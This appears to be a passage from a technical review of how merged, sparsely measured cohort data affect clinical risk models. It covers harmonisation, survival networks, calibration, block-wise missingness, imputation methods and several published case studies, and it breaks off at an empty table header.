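# Reliability of clinical prediction models trained on sparse, merged cohort data

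## How a merged cohort becomes training data for a risk model

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a person has a medical condition, or will develop one within a stated time, from facts that a clinic can collect, such as age, blood pressure or a blood test. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives two widely used examples: QRISK, which estimates the future risk of cardiovascular disease, and EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death shortly after heart surgery. Many such models are regression equations with a modest number of coefficients. A neural risk predictor uses a neural network instead. The network can fit curved relations and combinations of factors that nobody specified in advance, and some networks use a person's whole series of check-ups, whereas a simple regression uses one. A neural network also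 has many more parameters to fit, so it needs data from more patients, especially patients who went on to have the predicted event.

Few cohort studies, which recruit a group of people and follow them for years, have enough data to train a risk model, so researchers combine several into one dataset, called a merged cohort. The studies rarely match. One may have measured a blood protein that another did not, or called people back every year while another did so every four years. Some may have recruited patients long after their illness began. The combined table therefore has many empty cells, and how researchers handle them affects the risks that the trained model assigns to patients.

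### Pooling and harmonising

Pooling lets researchers reuse data that were expensive to collect, gain statistical power, and answer questions that no contributing study could answer alone, for instance because none followed people for long enough (Zhang, Behrendt and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical methods for retrospective harmonization of longitudinal epidemiological data*). Pooled datasets can be very large. For *Global Impact of Modifiable Risk Factors on Cardiovascular Disease and Mortality* (2023), the Global Cardiovascular Risk Consortium pooled data on 1,518,028 people from 112 cohorts.

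Before anyone can train a model on the pooled data, the data must be harmonised so that each variable means the same thing in every study. Much of this work is routine conversion, such as changing pounds to kilograms or recoding one questionnaire's answers into another's categories. The Consortium took its variable definitions from a single project, MORGAM, and asked studies outside that project to supply matching data. *The global landscape of contemporary longitudinal cohorts for cardiovascular research* (2026) distinguishes this kind of harmonisation after the fact, which often needs assumptions because the original variables were not identical, from harmonisation that studies plan in advance through shared protocols.

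Where no conversion rule exists, statisticians sometimes match distributions instead. Linear equating shifts and stretches one study's values until they have the same mean and standard deviation as another's. Suppose a clinic study has a mean blood pressure of 140 with a standard deviation of 20, and a population study has a mean of 125 with a standard deviation of 15. A clinic patient at 160, one standard deviation above the clinic mean, becomes 140 on the population scale. This adjustment is correct if the studies differed because of their instruments. If the clinic's patients really had higher blood pressure, it removes a real difference in a risk factor.

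Even careful harmonising loses information because it reduces each study's data to what all the studies have in common. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between requiring identical variables, which excludes some studies, and accepting looser matches to keep them. They also found that 125 of the 475 articles they screened in full did not describe the harmonising in detail, so readers cannot tell real differences between cohorts from those created by the recoding.

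### Predicting heart disease from pooled cohorts

The Cardiovascular Disease Lifetime Risk Pooling Project is a good example of this. It holds individual records on more than 200,000 people from twenty community studies, according to Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Network With a Smooth Monotonic Output Layer*. Some of its cohorts were also used to develop the Pooled Cohort Equations, four regression formulas that American cardiology bodies issued in 2013, one each for white women, white men, black women and black men. The formulas estimate the ten-year risk of a first heart attack, coronary death or stroke from age, systolic blood pressure, treatment for high blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol.

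Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of State-of-the-Art Neural Network Survival Models*, asked whether neural networks could do better with the same seven predictors. They trained on five of the project's cohorts and held out a sixth, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), as an outside test. They dropped 3,190 of the 26,406 people in the five cohorts, about 12%, because they were missing data from the first visit. Among the 23,216 who remained, 16% had an event over an average follow-up of 10.5 years. MESA contributed 4,259 people, of whom 7.8% had an event over about 11 years.

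An event here is the first heart attack, coronary death or stroke. Many participants had none before they moved away, died of something else or reached the end of the study. Their records are censored, meaning they are known only to have been event-free up to a certain date. A yes-or-no classifier for "event within ten years" cannot use the record of someone who left event-free after four years. Survival models can, because they are based on the hazard, the chance of having the event in a short interval among people who have not had it yet.

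If time runs in whole years and h₁, h₂, h₃ are the yearly hazards, the probability of staying event-free through year t is the survival function

S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ),

and the risk by year t is 1 − S(t). A constant yearly hazard of 2.2% gives S(10) of about 0.80, a ten-year risk of 20%. Nnet-survival, one of the three networks that Deng and colleagues tested, outputs a hazard for each interval directly. In training, a person with an event in year four contributes the term (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)h₄, and a person who left event-free after year four contributes (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄). Training adjusts the network to make such terms as large as possible. The arithmetic assumes that leaving carries no information about future risk. If people drop out because they are getting ill, the hazards come out too low.

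The other two networks, DeepSurv and Cox-nnet, build on the Cox model, as the Pooled Cohort Equations do. In a Cox model, a person's hazard is a baseline hazard, the same for everybody, times the exponential of a personal score. The equations compute this score as a weighted sum, while the networks use hidden layers. Training compares the score of each person who had an event with the scores of everyone still under observation at that moment, and the baseline hazard cancels out. Training therefore determines how people rank against one another, while the absolute level of risk comes from the baseline hazard, which is estimated separately from the training cohorts. Nnet-survival also learns the level of risk from the training cohorts, but without a separate step.

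### Discrimination and calibration

That division between ranking and level matters when judging the result. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people by risk. Its usual measure is the AUC, which *Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2024) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the event received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The C-statistic is a closely related measure for censored follow-up.

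The networks improved little on the C-statistics of the Pooled Cohort Equations. In MESA, the best C-statistics were 0.703 for white men (DeepSurv), 0.728 for white women (Cox-nnet), 0.681 for black men (the equations) and 0.732 for black women (DeepSurv). Only DeepSurv's improvement over the equations among black women was statistically significant. Black men had the worst scores and the smallest training group, 1,354 people. The seven predictors are well-studied risk factors whose links with disease are often close to linear, so Deng and colleagues thought a simpler model might suffice, which seems the natural interpretation.

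A model is well calibrated if, among people given a 10% risk, about 10% have the event. The crudest check, calibration-in-the-large, compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. Every model, old and new, failed this check in MESA. When Deng and colleagues split the participants into tenths by predicted risk, predicted rates for women reached about 43%, while observed rates reached only about 18%. For men, the figures were about 60% and 20%. Calibration was mostly good within the five training cohorts. MESA recruited more recently and had lower event rates, and its participants received intensive screening for early disease, which may have led those at highest risk to take preventive drugs.

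Recalibration, which rescaled the predictions by regression, removed most of the error. But Deng and colleagues fitted the rescaling on MESA's own outcomes, and a clinic that adopts a model today will not have its patients' ten-year outcomes for another ten years. Filled-in values played no part in this failure, because the data already excluded everyone with a missing baseline value. A model trained on a merged cohort can therefore give badly wrong risks in a new population even without imputation.

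For much the same reason, the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association recommended in March 2026 that the newer PREVENT equations replace the Pooled Cohort Equations (ACC, 2026). According to the guideline table in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), PREVENT has about the same discrimination as the older equations and much better calibration, and its risk estimates tend to be 40% to 50% lower.

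That difference affects patients because treatment rules use absolute risk. Under the new thresholds in Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, a cholesterol-lowering drug is reasonable after discussion at a ten-year risk of 3% to under 5%, and recommended at 5% or higher. Doubling every predicted risk leaves a model's AUC unchanged, but it moves a person from 4% to 8%, where the drug is recommended.

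### From a patient's record to a table of numbers

Deng and colleagues gave their models one row per person, from the first visit. Newer models also use the history from later visits. In *Incorporating longitudinal history of risk factors into atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk prediction*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Dynamic-DeepHit on eight years of check-ups from four of the project's cohorts, covering 15,565 people with 2,170 events. It reached an AUC of 0.815, against 0.792 for the Pooled Cohort Equations, with overlapping confidence intervals. A related network that used only the latest check-up reached 0.807, so most of the small gain came from the network and about a third from the history. Zhou and colleagues report larger gains from history. Their model used the first ten years of visits to predict risk in years 10 to 20. For white men, its C-index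 was 0.787, against 0.706 for a Cox model that used only the first visit. They evaluated how well the models ranked people by risk, and tested them on random fifths of the same pooled data.

Such histories are uneven across the four cohorts that Yu and colleagues used. Within the eight-year window, participants in one cohort typically had three examinations and those in the other three had two. The window ran from 1963 to 1971 in the Framingham Heart Study and from 2003 to 2011 in CARDIA, a study that began with young adults. Researchers also harmonise variables differently. Yu and colleagues counted former smokers as smokers, whereas Deng and colleagues used current smoking only, so a person who quit at thirty counts as a smoker only in the first analysis.

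The examples below use three invented studies with round numbers, because real cohorts differ in too many ways at once to isolate the effect of any single gap in them.

| Study | People | Visits | Biomarker | Ten-year event rate | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clinic patients | 2,000 | every year | measured | 20% | 400 |
| B, general population | 6,000 | every 4 years | never measured | 5% | 300 |
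| C, disease registry | 2,000 | every 2 years | measured | 10% | 200 |
| Pooled | 10,000 | mixed | 40% of people | 9% | 900 |

The people in Study C enrolled years after their disease began. None of the three studies had the pooled rate of 9%.

Researchers lay such records out on a grid to feed them to a network. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2016) uses three numbers for each variable at each visit: the value, a missingness mask (1 if someone measured it, 0 if not), and the time since the last measurement. Here are two imaginary participants, one from Study A who missed some tests and one from Study B.

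| Participant | Year | Blood pressure | Mask | Years since last | Biomarker | Mask | Years since last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 0 | 142 | 1 | 0 | 3.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Study A | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Study A | 2 | 150 | 1 | 2 | – | 0 | 2 |
| Study A | 3 | 147 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Study B | 0 | 128 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Study B | 4 | 131 | 1 | 4 | – | 0 | 4 |
| Study B | 8 | 135 | 1 | 4 | – | 0 | 8 |

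The time column starts at 0. At each later visit, it equals the time since the previous visit, plus the previous entry in the column if the variable was not measured at that visit. A measurement resets the count only for later visits, so the Study A participant's biomarker still shows 3 in year 3, when a new value is recorded. The Study B participant's biomarker was never measured, so its column counts years since enrolment.

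A network needs a number in every cell, so the empty cells have to be filled. *SurvBench* (Mesinovic and Zhu, 2025) describes a current procedure for hospital records. The software averages the measurements in each time window, drops variables that are present in fewer than 1% of the training windows, and writes the mask before it fills anything in. It then carries each patient's last value forward, or inserts the variable's average in the training data if there is no earlier value. In the table above, these steps would put 142 in the Study A participant's empty blood pressure cell and 3.1 in both of their empty biomarker cells. The Study B participant would receive the average biomarker value of the people who had one recorded, all of them clinic or registry patients.

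Conventions vary between papers, so readers comparing them have to check. In Zhou and colleagues' mask, 1 marks a missing value, the reverse of the table here. Their time column gives the time since the previous visit, with no separate count for each variable.

### Why a value is missing, and when it matters

The table shows which values are missing but not why. The statistician Donald Rubin's standard classification groups missing data by what the chance of a value being missing depends on. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example of each kind.

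Data are missing completely at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on nothing about the patient. For example, a laboratory technician might forget to enter a result, and be equally likely to forget any patient's. The patients with results are then a representative sample of all the patients.

Data are called missing at random, somewhat misleadingly, when the chance that a value is missing depends only on information in the dataset. In Digitale and colleagues' example, some patients' heights are missing, and whether a height is missing is related to the patient's weight and sex, which are recorded. Among patients of the same weight and sex, the recorded heights are a fair guide to the missing ones, so a regression on weight and sex can give reasonable estimates of the missing heights.

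Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on information the dataset lacks, often the missing value itself. For example, a doctor may skip a lactate test because they expect a normal result. The unmeasured lactates are then probably lower than the measured ones, so filling the gaps with the measured average would probably overestimate them. No test on the recorded data alone can establish whether data are missing not at random, because that would require the missing information.

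Missingness is informative when it is related to the outcome. Doctors monitor sicker patients more closely, so having a test result can be associated with a higher risk of death, whatever the result. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, call whatever produces the visits and measurements the observation process. In routine care, this process consists largely of patients' and doctors' decisions, while in a cohort study a protocol mostly determines it.

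How much any of this matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. A causal analysis might estimate how much a change in lactate would alter the chance of death. Doctors' selective ordering of tests is then a source of bias, and the analyst wants an unbiased coefficient with an accurate margin of error. The standard tool is multiple imputation, which fills each missing value several times with random draws, analyses every completed dataset and combines the results. The model that generates the draws must include the outcome for the results to be correct.

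A clinical prediction model must give accurate, well-calibrated risks for new patients. Tsvetanova and colleagues point out that this does not always require unbiased coefficients. It does require a way of handling missing values that still works when the model is used on a new patient, whose outcome is not yet known and so cannot be used for imputation. Mi and colleagues therefore favour deterministic imputation, which fills each gap with a single prediction from the patient's other variables, excluding the outcome.

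If doctors keep ordering lactate tests in the same way, a model can use the absence of a test to help predict the next patient's risk. Sisk and colleagues argue that prediction should treat such patterns as an opportunity, whereas causal work treats them as a nuisance. They add a caution about models that move to a setting with different measurement protocols. That caution also applies to a merged cohort, which contains several protocols from the start.

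### Three gaps and two repairs

The invented pool has three kinds of gaps. First, Study B has no biomarker data because its designers decided before enrolment not to collect any, a pattern called block-wise missingness. Second, visits come every one, two or four years and participants also skip individual tests, so one person's blood pressure and biomarker may date from different years. Third, Study C lacks its patients' early history because their records start at enrolment, some years into the disease. Anyone who died of the disease before then could not enrol, which statisticians call left truncation.

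Most pipelines address these problems with the same two repairs. The zero-order hold carries the last value forward until a new one arrives. The missingness mask leaves the filled value in place and adds a column that marks it as filled.

Neither the hold nor the mask handles all three gaps. The hold was designed for timing and can fill a skipped test only if an earlier one exists, so it can't fill in Study B's biomarker. The mask can mark every empty cell in the grid, including Study B's, but the grid begins at enrolment and has no cells for the years Study C's patients had their disease before then.

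## Variables that some studies never measured

Block-wise missingness, as in Study B's empty biomarker column, differs from the scattered gaps that appear when a participant skips a visit or a laboratory loses a sample. A study with scattered gaps still has other participants' values, which show the variable's average, spread and relation to age or blood pressure in that study. A study that never measured the variable has none of this information. Audigier, White and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple imputation for multilevel data with continuous and binary variables*, call a variable systematically missing in a study that never recorded it, and sporadically missing where only some people lack a value.

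Studies omit variables for ordinary reasons. *Hierarchical imputation of categorical variables* (Jolani, 2025) gives the example of a pooled heart failure project in which several studies have no values for brain natriuretic peptide because the blood test was too new. Merging more cohorts adds more of these gaps. *GENMETA-Lite* (Norton, Kraft and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast cancer consortium of 29 cohorts and more than 2.1 million women. Its shared list has over 100 variables, and each cohort lacks the ones its protocol left out.

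### How the empty columns identify the study

The pattern of missing variables can identify which hospital a patient came from. *Finite-Sample Hausdorff Bounds and Hadamard Sensitivity for Regressions with MNAR Covariates* (2026) gives a synthetic example with 13 patients from three hospitals and seven variables. For each pair of patients, the method divides the number of variables missing for both by the number missing for at least one, then links the pairs with high ratios. The linked patients form three separate groups that match the three hospitals, although the method uses no measured values.

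A neural network can learn to sort patients by study without being designed to. Training favours any input that helps predict the outcome, and knowing a patient's study helps because event rates differ between studies.

Suppose the biomarker in the invented pool has no effect on disease. Studies A and C measured it in 4,000 people, of whom 600 (15%) had the event. Study B did not measure it, and 300 of its 6,000 people (5%) had the event. A model whose only input is whether the biomarker was measured will predict 15% for the first group and 5% for the second.

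The AUC comes from comparing each of the 900 people who had the event with each of the 9,100 who did not, which makes 8.19 million pairs. In 3.42 million pairs, the person who had the event has the higher predicted risk. In another 3.75 million, the two predictions are equal, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (3.42 + 1.875) / 8.19, or about 0.65.

If Study C had also not recorded family history, the two empty columns together would identify which of the three studies each person came from. The model could then predict 20%, 5% and 10% for people in Studies A, B and C, and its AUC would rise to 0.67, close to the 0.681 that the Pooled Cohort Equations reached for black men in MESA with seven real risk factors. Within any one study, though, everyone would get the same prediction, so the AUC would be 0.5 and the model would not help decide which patients need treatment.

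At a new clinic that tests everyone and has an event rate of 5%, the model that uses only whether the biomarker was measured predicts a 15% risk for every patient. At a hospital with patients like Study A's but no biomarker test, it predicts 5% when the true rate is 20%. If a clinic started testing everyone halfway through the year, its predicted risks would triple even though its patients had not changed.

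Leaving out the mask does not solve this, because the usual pipeline fills Study B's column with an average, giving 6,000 people the same value. A linear model can make little use of that, but a neural network can learn a sharp dip in risk at that value.

A model can also learn which study a participant came from without using missing values. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) examines models that detect Parkinson's disease from gait. The data came from three sites, one of which supplied only healthy controls and another only patients. Adding the gait measurements to a model that already had site, age and sex changed the AUC by −0.0002. Missingness indicators alone had an AUC of 0.486, which is chance, so missing values did not account for the model's performance. Restricting a merged cohort to the variables that every study measured stops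 a model from identifying the study by its missing variables, but the model may still identify it in other ways.

### The Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group study

The best real test of these problems is *Accommodating heterogeneous missing data patterns for prostate cancer risk prediction* (Neumair, Kattan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted an online calculator that would estimate a man's chance of clinically significant prostate cancer before a biopsy. They trained on ten North American and European cohorts with 12,703 biopsies, 28% of which found such a cancer. They held out an eleventh cohort, from a European hospital, with 5,540 biopsies, 32% of which did.

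Every man had a recorded age and level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. Ten other risk factors, including prostate volume, rectal examination result and family history, were optional, and some cohorts had never collected some of them. Neumair and colleagues compared six common ways of handling the missing risk factors, all built on logistic regression, and applied each one to the risk factors available for each new patient.

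| Method | What it does with missing variables | Average predicted minus observed risk, in points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available cases | Fits one model to everyone who has the new patient's variables | −2.9 | 75.7% |
| Iterative selection | Does the same, then drops weak variables and adds interactions | −8.6 | 75.4% |
| Cohort ensemble | Fits a model in each cohort and averages the predictions | −7.1 | 76.4% |
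| Categorisation | Cuts every variable into categories, one of them "missing" | +3.5 | 76.6% |
| Missing indicator | Nearly the same, but keeps volume continuous and adds a mask for it | +4.2 | 77.4% |
| Imputation | Imputes 30 times in training; gives new patients the training averages | −13.3 | 75.9% |

In the held-out cohort, the AUCs all lie within two points of each other and their confidence intervals overlap. The calibration errors range from 4.2 points too high to 13.3 points too low, and none of their intervals includes zero. (One sentence in the paper gives 12.4 for imputation, but the table and the abstract both give 13.3.) With imputation, the average predicted risk was about 18% in a cohort where 32% of the biopsies found significant cancer. Predicting the training cohorts' average of 28% for every man would have been less than four points too low.

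The ranking held up well because a variable that a cohort never collected shifts the log-odds of everyone in that cohort by the same amount. A logistic model adds up contributions on the log-odds scale, and both the variable's mask and the training average used to impute it are the same for everyone in the cohort. If the shift halved everybody's odds, a man at 32% would drop to 19% and a man at 10% to about 5%, but their order would stay the same, and so would the AUC. PSA, age and the other measured factors also rank the men in much the same way whichever method is used. The predictions of any two methods had a correlation above 0.8.

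Adding prostate volume to a model improved its AUC but worsened its calibration. The group's older calculator, which used six of the risk factors, had an AUC of 66.9% in the held-out cohort and predicted risks 5.9 points too low. Adding volume alone raised the AUC to 75.6%, about as good as using all twelve factors, but the predicted risks were then 10.1 points too low.

A neural network could do worse than these logistic models. Most of the logistic models' terms are added, so an error that applies to a whole cohort mostly raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk. A network can combine the mask with every other input and learn, for example, to give PSA less weight whenever volume is missing. If that rule reflected only one training cohort's patients, it would also damage the ranking in a new hospital. Neumair and colleagues did not test networks, so their stable AUCs don't show that a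 network's AUC would be stable.

The study does not establish why imputation did so badly. One likely contributor is that the training imputations used each man's outcome, while a new patient's missing values were replaced with the average. The imputation also pooled all ten cohorts without accounting for which cohort each man came from.

The order of the six methods is less certain than the gap between ranking and calibration. When Neumair and colleagues held out each of the ten training cohorts in turn, available cases had the largest median error, 2.6 points, and iterative selection had the smallest, −0.2. Errors in individual cohorts ranged from −11 to +11 points, so a method's calibration in an outside hospital depends heavily on the hospital. Still, the error of available cases varied least from cohort to cohort, and Neumair and colleagues chose that method for their calculator.

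#### What the available-cases method leaves in place

The online calculator contains 1,024 separate models, one for each combination of ten optional risk factors. The smallest uses only PSA and age and is trained on all 12,703 biopsies. The largest uses all twelve factors, which were recorded for only 1,334 men from three cohorts.

Each extra answer a user enters can therefore change which cohorts the prediction comes from. The estimated effects also change. In the model with six standard factors, fitted to nine cohorts, African ancestry multiplies the odds of significant cancer by 1.26. In the twelve-factor model, it multiplies them by 0.68, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 1.03. This change may come partly from adjusting for more factors, partly from chance, and partly from having only three cohorts left.

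In the invented pool, the available-cases model uses all 10,000 people to predict a 9% risk for a patient without a biomarker result. For the same patient with a result, it can use only Studies A and C, and it predicts 15%, even though the biomarker has no effect on disease. Dropping the mask and fitting a separate model for each pattern of missing data still lets differences between studies affect the prediction, because the pattern determines which studies supply the training data.

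Neumair, Kattan and colleagues (2021) warned in the preprint of their study that the missing-indicator method mixes up the effect of a missing category with the effect of the cohort. As evidence, they reported that men with no recorded volume had nearly zero odds of cancer compared with other men, which they thought "can only be a cohort effect".

The warning is right, but that piece of evidence may have a more mundane explanation. The calculator uses the logarithm of prostate volume. Unless the model first centred that logarithm, it compares men with missing volumes to a man whose logarithm is zero, meaning an impossibly small prostate of one cubic centimetre. In the twelve-factor model, each doubling of volume divides the odds by four, so a man with an ordinary prostate of 40 cubic centimetres has 1/1,600 of the odds of that reference man. Men with missing volumes would then appear to have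 almost no risk even if they were average.

### Imputing a variable that a study never measured

Imputation performed poorly in the prostate study, but that study used a simple method that did not account for cohort. Statisticians have developed better methods for systematically missing variables, though all of them rely on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data.

An analyst can impute Study B's biomarker by using Studies A and C to estimate how it depends on variables such as age and blood pressure, then applying that relation to Study B's participants. This works if people with the same values of those variables have the same distribution of biomarker values in all three studies. For example, suppose Studies A and C recruited clinic patients, many of them already ill, and Study B recruited from the general population. If people with a blood pressure of 130 average 3.0 on the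 biomarker in the clinics but 2.2 in the general population, the imputed values for Study B would be too high on average. The pooled data can't reveal this error because they contain no biomarker values from Study B.

Some teams choose not to impute variables that a study never measured. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, reproduces a protocol in which the team decided against imputing these systematically missing variables "for practical reasons". The team planned to fill scattered gaps using only data from the same study.

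Multilevel imputation, which Audigier and colleagues review, goes some way towards admitting the uncertainty. In a simple form, the model for person i in study k is

biomarker = β · (the person's other variables) + bₖ + random error,

where bₖ is the amount by which study k runs higher or lower than the average study. An ordinary regression would estimate a separate bₖ for every study, which is impossible for Study B because it has no biomarker values. A multilevel model treats the bₖ as draws from a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve from the studies that did measure the variable. For Study B, it draws a new value from the curve each time it creates an imputed dataset.

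Suppose ten studies had measured the biomarker and their averages were centred on 3.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Study B's imputed average would then vary between roughly 2.5 and 4.1 from one imputed dataset to the next. The final margins of error would be wider, as they should be, because Study B's true average is unknown. The method still assumes that Study B's average comes from the same distribution as the others. It also needs enough studies to estimate the standard deviation of that distribution, and Audigier and colleagues conclude that results are valid only with a large number of studies. In the invented pool, two studies measured the biomarker, which is hardly enough to estimate how studies vary.

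Multilevel imputation has little bias when its conditions hold. Jolani simulated merged datasets of 3,000 people divided among 6 to 30 studies, deleted variables from some studies, and compared how well this and other methods recovered the original coefficients. A simpler method, which gives studies that didn't measure a variable the average of the other studies' intercepts, understated the differences between studies. Discarding the incomplete records gave the largest errors and, in a real collection of 15 kidney disease studies, left only 1,615 of 4,774 patients, from six studies.

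Jolani's simulation picked at random which studies would lack a variable. In practice, though, a clinic may run a test because its patients are ill, and the analysis goes wrong in such cases. Jolani accepts that such cases can occur and suggests repeating the analysis under different assumptions about the missing values.

*Multiple imputation of systematically missing data on gait speed* (Thiesmeier, Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) used four Swedish cohorts of older people, one of which, Blekinge, had not recorded walking speed. In the other three, 21%, 49% and 68% of people walked faster than 1.2 metres a second. The paper tested three imputation methods on simulated versions of all four cohorts, giving Blekinge the average of the other three and assuming that walking speed affected mortality equally everywhere. The best method came within 1% of the true effects and the others within 10%, but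 the simulation did not test how the methods perform when the unmeasured cohort is far from the average or when the effect differs between cohorts.

The methods work if the share of fast walkers in Blekinge is about average. But Blekinge's participants look more like those of Skåne, the cohort with the fewest fast walkers. In Blekinge, 47% were 80 or older and 26% died within five years, compared with 41% and 27% in Skåne. The real share of fast walkers in Blekinge could easily be well below average.

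Norton and colleagues' method, GENMETA-Lite, has each cohort fit a regression on the variables it measured, then combines the results into one full model without filling in individual values. For example, suppose the true outcome score is 2 × blood pressure + 1 × biomarker, and the biomarker rises by 0.5 for each unit of blood pressure. A study that measured both finds a weight of 2 for blood pressure. A study without the biomarker finds 2.5, because blood pressure also stands in for the missing variable. Averaging 2 and 2.5 would be wrong for both studies. GENMETA-Lite instead takes the 0.5 from a reference sample with every variable measured and uses it to work out what the second study's 2.5 implies about the full model.

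In simulations with five studies and ten variables, GENMETA-Lite had an average bias of 1.5% when the outcome followed a linear model, compared with 16.4% for plain averaging and 32.4% for imputation. Most clinical outcomes are yes-or-no events, however, and for those its bias was about 16%, no real improvement on plain averaging, while imputation's was 41.6%. The basic method also assumes that the variables have the same distribution in every study and in the reference sample, which Norton and colleagues say "cannot be verified in practice". Their remedy reweights the reference sample to resemble each study, but only on the variables that the study measured.

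### Models that accept absent blocks

The blood pressure example also shows why one network can predict poorly on a merged cohort. The best weight for blood pressure is 2 for people with a biomarker value and 2.5 for people without one. *Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a single pooled model cannot match the best rule for every pattern of missing variables, its predictions for some patterns will be worse than they could have been. Fitting a separate model to each pattern avoids this but leaves little data for the rare patterns.

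MOSAIC is a compromise that fits a preliminary model to everyone, then uses only the people with a given pattern of missing variables to estimate a correction for that pattern. This is sensible in a single hospital where only some patients have a scan. In a merged cohort, however, a pattern of missing variables often belongs to one study, so the correction would also reflect that study's event rate. In the hypothetical pool, the model would again predict 15% for people with a biomarker result.

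#### SHIFT and training on simulated gaps

Another approach trains the network with some variables missing. *SHIFT* (Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues, 2026) uses tumour genes to predict how long cancer patients will survive. Hospitals test for different sets of genes, so a model trained on a wide panel may have to make predictions from a narrow one.

SHIFT is a transformer that turns each gene into a vector and combines the vectors through attention, which computes how much each one contributes. The mask blocks the vectors of missing genes, so the zeros that fill the gaps never affect the prediction. During training, SHIFT also hides a random share of each patient's genes, from none to half. It picks a new share in every pass through the data, so the network has to predict from many different subsets. Because the hiding is random, the choice of hidden genes carries no information about where the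 patient came from.

In the hardest test, on a type of lung cancer, Yavuz and colleagues trained models on 470 patients with 197 genes and tested them on 102 patients from a US centre that had measured only 22 of those genes. SHIFT had a C-index of 0.570, as did a Cox model that filled in the 175 missing genes with their training averages. Filling them in from the most similar training patients worked much worse. With this method, a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, had a C-index of 0.437. The best model that used only the 22 shared genes reached 0.528.

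These figures come from averaging the predictions of five trained copies of each model. Averaging the five copies' scores instead gives 0.537 for SHIFT and 0.558 for DeepSurv with average-filled genes. SHIFT therefore does about as well here as the simplest imputation, without imputing any values, and neither is far above chance.

Yavuz and colleagues also merged the 102 US patients into the training data and tested on a separate cohort of 101 patients with all 197 genes measured. The C-index rose from 0.602 to 0.629, which suggests that a cohort with 89% of its variables missing can still help. The evidence is thin because the test cohort is small, the paper has no full set of significance tests, and the C-index of an average of the three best copies fell slightly, from 0.567 to 0.566.

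The simulated gaps also still partly reveal which study a patient came from. Random masking hid at most 98 of the 197 genes, while the US patients always lacked at least 175, so a network trained on both cohorts could recognise the US patients by their number of missing genes. Yavuz and colleagues acknowledge that their masking is random, whereas real gaps may follow fixed patterns at each site. They measured only how well the model ranked patients by risk, so their results would not show a shift in the level of predicted risk, which was the main fault in the prostate study.

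#### Stacking in the PIONeeR study

Researchers can also handle missing blocks of variables without neural networks. PIONeeR is a French study of 437 patients with advanced lung cancer receiving immunotherapy at 17 hospitals. It collected 378 measurements from eight sources, such as routine blood tests, tumour staining and genetic sequencing, and 39% of the values are missing. One source, blood vessel measurements, exists only for the 45% of patients at the coordinating centre in Marseille.

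Boussena, Monville and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodality Stacking with Blockwise missing values*, trained two small survival models on each data source, using only the patients who had data from that source. A final model then combined their risk scores. A patient without genetic sequencing lacks two scores instead of more than a hundred measurements, and the method fills in both scores with averages. The final model also received the share of missing values in each source, so it could have learned from the missingness itself.

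The best version had a C-index of 0.690 for predicting when the cancer would progress or the patient would die, compared with 0.679 for the same type of model trained on all 378 imputed measurements. A linear model improved more, from 0.580 to 0.664, while gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, did not improve. Imputing the raw data before stacking made almost no difference, and Boussena and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty in PIONeeR was the number of variables.

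The missingness inputs contributed almost nothing. This is consistent with the invented pool, because Boussena and colleagues found little evidence that the gaps were related to prognosis. Survival curves did not differ significantly between patients in Marseille and elsewhere, or between patients with and without a given source for six of the eight sources. The differences for the other two disappeared after adjusting for whether immunotherapy was the patient's first treatment.

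A study of 437 patients could miss a modest difference, and Boussena and colleagues tested the PIONeeR models only on other patients from the same hospitals. Still, the result is expected when every hospital enrols similar patients under a single protocol, because the hospital then does little to predict the outcome. Merged cohorts are seldom this uniform. The same check would clearly fail in the invented pool, where the event rates are 15% and 5%.

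## Measurements taken at different times and rates

Studies can measure the same variables on different schedules. All three studies in the invented pool record blood pressure, but Study A does so every year, Study C every two years and Study B every four. The schedule limits what a network can learn from the values and can also reveal which study a person came from.

Sampling is irregular when the intervals between one variable's measurements are uneven. The Study A participant in the earlier table had blood pressure readings in years 0, 2 and 3, so the intervals were two years and one year. Sampling is asynchronous when different variables are measured at different times in the same person. That participant's biomarker values date from years 0 and 3, so the year 2 blood pressure reading has no matching biomarker value. *BITS* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting irregular series, uses essentially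 these definitions. *Time-IMM* (2025), a collection of irregular datasets, lists merging sources with different sampling rates as a separate cause of asynchrony. Its example is outdoor air sensors that report at different frequencies.

### Gaps that the grid creates

Study B measures blood pressure on a regular schedule, so it has no missing values if its participants attend every visit. When an analyst puts those values on the same yearly grid as Study A's, three of every four of Study B's cells are empty. The table shows how changing the cell width affects the pooled blood pressure data, assuming that nobody misses a visit.

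| Width of each cell | Empty cells, Study A | Empty cells, Study B | Empty cells, Study C | Empty cells, whole pool | Visits discarded if a cell keeps one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
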